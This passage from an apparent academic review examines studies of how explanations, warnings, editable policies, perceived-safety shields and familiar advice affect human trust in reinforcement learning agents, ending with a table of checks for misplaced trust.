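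The 231 participants, recruited online, each received one explanation format. They first watched a one-minute video of the car that ended either in a crash or at a finish line, although the same policy was driving in both. They then watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next. After receiving the explanation, they made the predictions again and rated the agent.

People who read the tree predicted the car's behavior correctly more often than people who read either text, by an estimated margin of more than one question in four. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and found the program the hardest to use. A developer who chose a format based on user preference would have picked one that left users worse at predicting the car's behavior.

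The best format also depended on the reader's computing experience. People with little experience did relatively better with the simplified text, while more experienced people benefited less from text than from trees and programs. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task.

Tambwekar and Gombolay also combined predictions and confidence into one score. Each correct answer added the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and each wrong answer subtracted it. The score was the total after the explanation minus the total before. Someone who answered all four questions correctly both times, but became more confident, could go from

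4 × 0.4 = 1.6 to 4 × 0.8 = 3.2

and score 1.6 without predicting anything better. The tree's advantage over the texts doesn't depend on this, because it also appears in the plain count of correct answers.

None of the formats significantly changed people's trust. Calibrated trust would produce this result, since every format described the same policy and the car was equally trustworthy in all of them, so it need not mean that the explanations failed. It could equally mean that people gave the question little thought. They had nothing at stake, and the researchers suggest that a simulation may not have made them feel the consequences of a crash.

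Seeing the agent crash in the opening video made people like the idea of using it less, although they predicted its actions as well as those who had not seen the crash. This reaction was not irrational, since a crash is evidence about a policy, but each group had seen only one outcome when the policy could lead to either a crash or no crash.

### A rating question and a claim about trust

*Why? Why not? When?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2022) presents PolicyExplainer, a visual interface that answers questions about why an agent took an action, why it didn't take another, and when it takes a particular action. It derives the answers from a decision tree fitted to the agent's choices. The tree agrees with the agent in at least 99 percent of states, so fidelity is not the main concern.

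The PolicyExplainer paper reports that visual explanations increased trust. The evidence is one rating question, which ten computer science students answered after using PolicyExplainer and an interface that gave explanations as text. The students rated PolicyExplainer significantly higher for trust, understanding and ease. Some had given up on the text explanations because they were too long.

In this comparison, both interfaces explained a simple taxi agent that behaved correctly. The ratings show that the students preferred the clearer interface, and perhaps that it made them more willing to trust a good agent. They don't show whether the students would have trusted a bad agent less. An attractive interface could raise trust in good and bad agents alike, which Jacovi and colleagues describe as unwarranted trust. The trust ratings that people gave after watching clips of the Ms. Pac-Man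 policies don't answer this question either.

Mishra and colleagues had a better opportunity in another task, where they had trained a robot that could carry two boxes to pick up only one at a time, without telling participants. All ten participants found this task the most interesting, and they used the interface to make sense of the robot's behaviour. But the researchers did not compare trust in this robot with trust in one that used its full capacity. They also claim increased trust among domain experts, based on sessions with three HIV researchers. From those sessions, they report praise for the interface's clarity and suggestions for improving it, but no measurement of trust.

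### Telling people about a fault in advance

A plain warning might calibrate people's trust even if reading an explanation doesn't. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Participants watched a simulated program identify letters as S or H. The program was a classifier, not a reinforcement learning agent, and participants never had to decide whether to use its answers.

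Each participant watched four versions for 160 letters each. Two versions were right 60 percent of the time and two were right 90 percent of the time. At each level, one version was equally accurate for both letters and the other was biased, meaning it was more accurate for one letter. The biased 60 percent version was right 80 percent of the time for one letter and 40 percent for the other, while the biased 90 percent version was right 95 and 85 percent of the time. Before each biased version, the researchers told half the participants which letter it handled better. After each version, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 5, both overall and for each letter.

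People gave the 90 percent versions higher trust ratings, and in the biased 60 percent version they trusted the program more for the letter it performed better on. These results meet the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, because trust changed when the researchers changed the program's trustworthiness.

The warning had no detectable effect, and people who received it gave much the same ratings as people who did not. Stites and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity when the program made a mistake. One late response was stronger when the more reliable program erred, so the method could detect an effect of reliability. That response did not differ between people who knew about the bias and people who didn't.

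The most informative case is the biased 90 percent version, which made three times as many mistakes on one letter as on the other. Neither group rated the two letters differently. The warning did not help, even though observation alone had not revealed the difference and so left room for improvement.

Stites and colleagues conclude that people develop trust mainly by watching a system perform. They overstate their results when they say that ratings did not differ between the two letters at all, because the ratings differed clearly for the 60 percent version. Each group also had only 12 people, and the warning identified the better letter but not how much better it was. Participants gave their ratings after watching 160 answers, so a warning could still matter to someone deciding whether to use a system for the first time.

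Stites and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by De Visser and colleagues, that is closer to the claims engineers make for encoded knowledge. De Visser and colleagues told people that either experts or novices had created a program, though it performed the same in both cases. The label had no effect on people's brain responses to the program's errors. Stites and colleagues believe that what people saw the program do outweighed what they had heard about its makers.

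### Changing the knowledge as well as the explanation

In the studies described so far, the researchers varied the advice, how it was presented or what people were told about it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) also let people change the policy. The table shows how the conditions differed in each study.

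| Study | What the researchers varied | Did the knowledge in the policy vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Whether the advice was safe | No, there was no policy |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | Format of the explanation, opening video | No |
| Mishra and colleagues | Interface | No |
| Stites and colleagues | Reliability, bias and whether people knew of the bias | No, the program was simulated |
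| Paleja and colleagues | Whether people could see or edit the policy, and how it was trained | Partly, through users' edits |

Paleja and colleagues used Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent cook soup together. They trained a decision tree for each of two kitchens with reinforcement learning, then used a program to prune the trees to two and three leaves without changing their behaviour. The inputs were meaningful facts, such as what each player was holding, and the actions were whole tasks, such as fetching an onion. The policies were therefore about as easy to read as a policy can be.

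Fifty people, ten in each of five groups, played four rounds in each kitchen. The first group could edit the tree between rounds. The second saw a tree that the agent retrained after each round. The third saw a tree that never changed, and the fourth played with the same tree but couldn't see it. The fifth played with a neural network that they couldn't inspect.

Comparing the third and fourth groups isolates the effect of seeing the policy, and seeing it did not improve the teams' scores. With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Players may also learn little from a two-leaf tree that they wouldn't notice during the game.

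In the larger kitchen, where players could choose whether to cooperate, people who edited the tree scored higher than those who could only look at it or couldn't see it. They also found working with the agent more fluent than people who played with the retrained tree or the hidden one did. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced the players to pass each other ingredients, editing gave no significant advantage, though a few people who edited did better than anyone who played with the network.

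The network was the strongest partner from the start. In simulated games before the experiment, it averaged 403 points to the tree's 315 in one kitchen and 295 to 171 in the other. In the larger kitchen, people trusted it more than they trusted the retrained tree or the hidden tree. Its performance may explain their trust, but readability can't, because they couldn't read the network. This agrees with what Stites and colleagues found for a much simpler task.

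Letting players edit the policy is the closest any of these studies comes to varying encoded knowledge, since a player who adds a rule about when to pass an onion is putting human knowledge into the policy. But the players were not experts, and editing also gave them more control, more time with the tree and, in one kitchen, a better teammate. Any of these could explain why they enjoyed the collaboration more. In their wildfire study, Silva and Gombolay did encode people's rules in the policies, but they didn't ask those people whether they trusted the results.

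To separate these influences, researchers would need two policies that perform equally well, one built from an expert's rules and one learned without them. Only some participants would be able to read their policy. Each policy would also need a version with a known fault, so that researchers could test whether participants relied on it less.

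## When trust in encoded knowledge is misplaced

People can have sensible reasons for trusting a policy, such as knowing that an expert wrote its rules or having approved it themselves, and still be wrong about what it will do. The rules may have been mistaken, or training may have changed the policy since anyone last looked at it. Sometimes what reassured people had little to do with how well the policy works. People also make the opposite error, rejecting a good policy because it doesn't do the task the way they would.

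### When the expert's rules are wrong

Silva and Gombolay tested the effect of wrong rules by introducing errors into the rules they had written for three tasks. Before training, they randomly negated weights, thresholds and leaf values at a rate of 5, 10 or 15 percent.

The damage from reversing the sign of a number in an encoded rule depends on which number it is. Suppose a cart-pole rule pushes right when the pole's angle is above 0.05 radians. If the weight on the angle changes from 1 to −1, the rule pushes right when the pole leans left by more than 0.05 radians, which makes the pole fall faster. If only the threshold changes sign, the rule pushes right when the angle is above −0.05 radians, which is still correct for most angles.

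The table shows average cumulative reward in thousands.

| Starting rules | Cart-pole | Lunar lander | StarCraft II exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's rules | 449 | 86 | 8.9 |
| 5% negated | 426 | 50 | 5.1 |
| 10% negated | 369 | 45 | 5.9 |
| 15% negated | 424 | 45 | 4.1 |
| Random numbers | 401 | 55 | −1.3 |

On cart-pole, agents with 15 percent of the numbers in their rules negated did almost as well as agents with intact rules. Agents with only 10 percent negated did worse than those with 15 percent, perhaps by chance or because the mistakes fell in more important places. On the lunar lander, agents with damaged rules did no better than agents that started from random numbers. In StarCraft II, agents with damaged rules lost between a third and a little over half of their reward, but still did much better than agents with no rules.

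An agent that recovers from wrong rules no longer follows them, because training has altered or outweighed them. If a real expert had made the mistakes, the developers could truthfully say that an expert wrote the policy's rules, and users might trust the policy for that reason, even though it reached its score by departing from them. The expert could not vouch for the new rules without reading them. If the agent doesn't recover, as on the lander, the expert's reputation makes the policy seem more credible, though it is no better than one built without expertise.

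Random sign changes are also unlike most human mistakes. An expert who misunderstands a task may repeat the same error in every rule, or leave something out. The cart-pole rule that ignores the pole has no wrong signs, so this experiment doesn't show how well training would repair it.

### When the policy changes after people have judged it

Some systems keep learning from their users. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether people can tell if their own feedback has improved a policy. Their 280 online participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each step.

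In each of five rounds, participants corrected any of the agent's actions they disagreed with. A program then proposed the policy, from a small set trained in advance, that best matched the person's corrections so far. That policy could still be worse overall, because the corrections came from only a few situations. The researchers told participants that updates could make the agent better or worse.

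One group only received a notice that the agent had changed. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One saw them on the board where they had just given feedback, another on a random board, and the third on a board where the two policies' scores differed most.

When an update made the policy worse across a standard set of 18 boards, people who saw the contrasting board rejected it 72.7 percent of the time. People who saw the feedback board rejected it only 42.0 percent of the time, despite the warning. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to assume that feedback helps.

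The demonstration may explain part of the result. In the group that received only notices, updates raised the score on the feedback board 74 percent of the time, but raised the average across all 18 boards only 65 percent of the time. Some updates therefore looked like improvements on the one board people saw but were harmful elsewhere. The same-board group was good at judging that board. When an update was an improvement, 89.8 percent of their choices were correct, compared with 77.7 percent in the contrasting-board group.

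At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next game, with a possible bonus based on its score. The contrasting-board group was the only one in which people who let the agent play had better agents than people who played themselves, so their reliance followed the agent's quality, as calibrated trust requires. Yet they were no more satisfied with their demonstrations than the same-board group, who felt more strongly that the demonstrations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent.

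This remedy may be hard to use outside the laboratory. The program found the contrasting board by scoring both policies with the correct scoring rule, and a program that has that rule could also reject harmful updates itself. Developers often ask for feedback because nobody can write down a complete scoring rule. They could instead show situations where the two policies choose different actions, though some of those differences might not matter.

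### When the limits are built to feel safe

Experts usually limit a robot's behaviour to prevent harm, but engineers can also set limits by asking people how safe the robot seems. The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction* (Linard, 2022) separate objective, normative and perceived safety. A delivery robot could meet every official standard and rarely touch anyone, yet still frighten people by passing close to them. A robot with faulty brakes could seem safe because it moves slowly and politely.

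Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately aim for perceived safety. They argue that shields designed for the worst case usually restrict an agent too much. (*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes a benefit of such shields: in one of its tasks, assuming a hostile opponent left the agent free to concentrate on learning its job.)

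In one of their tasks, a mobile robot has to reach a goal without running into people, and the shield sets the minimum distance it must keep. Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, explains the procedure:

1. Train a policy with the current shield.
2. Show people examples of its behaviour and ask for ratings from "very unsafe" to "very safe".
3. Use the ratings to adjust the shield, then train again.
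4. Stop when the shield has almost stopped changing.

The adjustment is a weighted average. Let m be the shield's current distance and v the uncertainty about it, expressed as a variance. If n ratings suggest an average distance of r, with a variance of u, then

new distance = ( m/v + n·r/u ) / ( 1/v + n/u )

Suppose the robot currently keeps 1 metre away, with a variance of 0.04, and four ratings indicate 1.5 metres, each with a variance of 0.16. The new distance is (25 + 37.5) / (25 + 25), or 1.25 metres.

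The formula uses people's ratings and the previous distance, but not the robot's speed or braking distance. If the robot needs 1.4 metres to stop, a distance of 1.25 metres is too short, even if people find it comfortable. More ratings would not correct the distance unless the raters noticed the danger.

Marta and colleagues report that the method tolerates noisy feedback. In Pek's lunar lander example, the shield limits use of the main engine, and simulated users count use above 85 percent as unsafe. The shield reached a suitable limit even when half of the feedback was random, though it took longer. Averaging can remove random errors but not a mistake that everyone shares, such as underestimating how long a heavy robot takes to stop.

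A study with a real robot shows how perceived safety can rise while the safety rules stay the same. In *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to place obstacles and a goal on a grid and choose how the robot should travel, for example by passing obstacles clockwise. Their shield first removes unsafe moves, then replaces the agent's move with the preferred one if that is safe and has at least as high a Q-value. If every Q-value starts at zero, the preference decides every early tie. Later, if going east has a Q-value of 5 and going north has a Q-value of 3, the agent will go east even if its user prefers north.

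Each participant tried four versions of the robot, with and without preferences and with and without spoken reasons for its moves. They rated the version with both as safer than each of the others, including the one that used the same shield and followed preferences but gave no reasons. The reasons may have helped people understand the robot, but they did not change which moves the shield allowed.

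Angelopoulos and colleagues measured safety by asking how safe people would feel interacting with the robot again. This reasonably measures comfort, but not the risk of an accident. People's preferences could also slow the robot's learning, as they did when people asked it to travel south or anticlockwise. Engineers could address both comfort and accident risk by using the robot's speed and braking ability to calculate a minimum distance from people, then using people's ratings only to increase it.

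### When the policy works the way its user does

Air traffic controllers develop their own ways of solving a conflict, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. One controller may turn an aircraft behind the other, while a colleague prefers to turn it in front. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) uses its title phrase to mean the match between the problem-solving style a decision aid appears to have and that of its user.

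To test whether this match affects acceptance, Westin recorded how 16 professional controllers solved simulated conflicts. The controllers later faced the same conflicts with the map rotated and the entry and exit points renamed, so that they wouldn't recognise the conflicts. They believed an automated aid was advising them, but each suggestion was a recorded human solution, either the controller's own or a colleague's contrasting one, which was also safe.

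Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. They may have had good reasons for this preference, such as a shorter detour, but safety alone can't explain the difference. Controllers would probably also favor a policy built from their own rules, even if the rules were poor. Westin warns that such systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform.

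Even so, controllers rejected their own solutions 61 out of 256 times (23.8 percent), according to TU Delft, the Dutch university where Westin worked.

To find out why controllers reject replays of their own earlier solutions, Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, had 14 Swedish controllers each solve one conflict four times. Ten were consistent across all four attempts by at least one of four definitions, such as always turning one aircraft behind the other. Westin's thesis adds that controllers were consistent in such broad choices but not in details such as the direction or exact angle of a turn. A controller could therefore reject a replay because it turned an aircraft further than seemed necessary that day.

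To test whether controllers were biased against machines, the researchers also gave five experienced controllers 20 pieces of advice, presenting some as a colleague's and some as a machine's. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20, so acceptance rates for the two sources could hardly differ. In questionnaires, they rated the advice presented as a colleague's as slightly safer, although the solutions were identical. Some also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so even a very high acceptance rate may not indicate trust.

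Westin and colleagues state that conformance "says nothing about the quality of decisions" and can reproduce human errors. But they propose that a new system begin by imitating its user, then gradually move towards better solutions as trust grows. Controllers might learn better methods this way, but they would be trusting a different kind of advice because they had come to trust familiar advice. They would need separate evidence that the new advice was better.

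MAHALO, a later European project, studied conformance together with transparency. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* sorts systems into four types and calls a system that is high in both "perfect AI", because the user can say, "It's doing the right thing, and I understand why". The label is misleading, since conformance measures only whether the system agrees with the user. If a controller habitually leaves too little space between aircraft, a conformal and transparent system would do the same and clearly explain how.

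### When the explanation is made to mislead

People can also design explanations to hide a model's faults. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) point out in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can closely match an opaque model's outputs without reflecting the model's biases. They developed a way to generate misleading explanations and showed, in a study with domain experts, that they could be used to manipulate users into trusting a problematic model.

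An explanation can have high fidelity and still be false. Suppose a hospital's policy uses patients' type of insurance to allocate intensive-care beds, although the hospital forbids this. The policy's developer trains a readable tree to imitate it but leaves insurance out of the tree's inputs. If a patient's ward reveals their insurance in 97 percent of cases, the tree can use the ward instead and agree with the policy at least that often. Every test in the tree would look acceptable, even though the policy uses insurance.

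An auditor could expose the deception by changing only the insurance type in patients' records. This would change some of the policy's decisions but none of the tree's, because the tree does not use insurance type.

Developers can mislead readers in the same way without meaning to. In Pong, the agent was following the opponent's paddle, but "the agent follows the ball" would have fitted almost every moment of ordinary play. Readers can also misunderstand a policy if they see a discretised tree while the soft tree runs, or if a named concept carries information beyond what its name describes.

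Correct explanations don't guarantee good judgement either. In *Explainable recommendation*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021) asked 16 doctors and pharmacists to think aloud while deciding whether to follow a program's advice on prescriptions. All of the advice came with an explanation, and an outside medical expert judged some of the advice right and some wrong. The researchers found that participants could agree or disagree without much thought, whichever of five kinds of explanation they received. They suggest designs that interrupt habitual responses, but say these still need testing.

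### When people reject a sound policy

Experts can mistake good advice for bad when it differs from their habits. Westin, Borst and colleagues studied this for the MAHALO project in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden. The controllers received advice based on their own usual solutions, advice from a model trained on the group's solutions, and advice from a reinforcement learning agent. The agent used no data from controllers and tried to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

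In one of the Italian conflicts, controllers agreed more with the agent's advice than with the personal or group advice, while in one of the Swedish conflicts they preferred the personal and group advice. The researchers had little data on each controller, so they constructed the personal advice from patterns in past solutions. The Italian controllers sometimes rated it as less like their own solutions than the agent's advice was.

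The agent's target distance between aircraft explained more about how controllers responded to its advice. The agent aimed for 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles in Italy and about 10.5 in Sweden. Controllers whose usual distance was close to the target generally responded better, though not on every measure.

Suppose a controller usually keeps aircraft 10 miles apart and the agent suggests a smaller turn that leaves 6.6 miles. In Westin's earlier experiment, aircraft at the same height counted as too close if they were less than 5 miles apart. The advice is safe by that standard and the smaller turn saves fuel, so rejecting it out of habit would be a mistake. But the larger margin could be sensible if the pilot might respond slowly or the wind might change. The rejection alone doesn't show whether the controller is following habit or allowing for these risks.

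More information did not reliably make controllers more accepting of advice. In one Italian conflict, as the display showed more about the advice's target distance, agreement with the group advice rose, while agreement with the personal advice and the agent's advice fell. Westin and colleagues suggest that such details help controllers notice when advice departs from their own preference. They argue that transparency should help people make an informed decision, even if they reject the advice.

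*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a way to learn from rejections. Its agent, Mallard, chooses from a library of controllers' strategies and displays the conflict it has identified, the strategy it has selected and the planned manoeuvres. Controllers would either accept the plan or offer an alternative, and researchers would record when and why they preferred the alternative. These records could help separate a useful local practice from a personal habit, but someone would still have to compare the results of both solutions to find out which was better.

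Well-founded safety limits can also lose people's trust. *Safety with Agency* (2025) considers safety filters that correct a racing driver's steering or braking, and warns that unpredictable, unexplained corrections can erode the driver's confidence in the system. A driver might then switch off a filter that had prevented crashes. The paper's filter is designed to leave the driver more control, and drivers may find it easier to work with. But it relies on a neural network that learns which actions are safe without a model of the car, so engineers have no written safety model to check.

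### A check for each condition

Reading the policy would reveal only some of these problems. Finding the others requires running it, changing its inputs or comparing it with outside evidence. The table also includes faults in safety models and the tendency to approve specifications that allow failure.

| Why trust may be misplaced | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The expert's rules are wrong | Train a second agent without the rules and compare the results |
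| Training has replaced the expert's rules | Compare the finished policy's actions with those of the original rules |
| An update has made the policy worse | Run the old and new policies in many situations, including those where they differ most |
| People's feelings set the safety limit | Measure collisions, near misses and stopping distances separately from ratings |
| The advice is familiar to the user | Compare outcomes for familiar and unfamiliar advice |
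| The explanation hides an input that the policy uses | Change that input alone and see whether the policy's action changes |
| People see a simplified copy of the policy | Run the displayed and running policies on the same states, and compare their actions and rewards |
| A concept carries extra information | Replace its estimated value with the true one and see whether the action changes even when the estimate was correct |
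| The safety model is wrong | Compare its predictions with data from the real environment |
| The specification allows failure | Search for a run that satisfies the specification but fails the task |
| Users reject a sound policy out of habit | Record their reasons and compare the results of their choices with those of the rejected advice |
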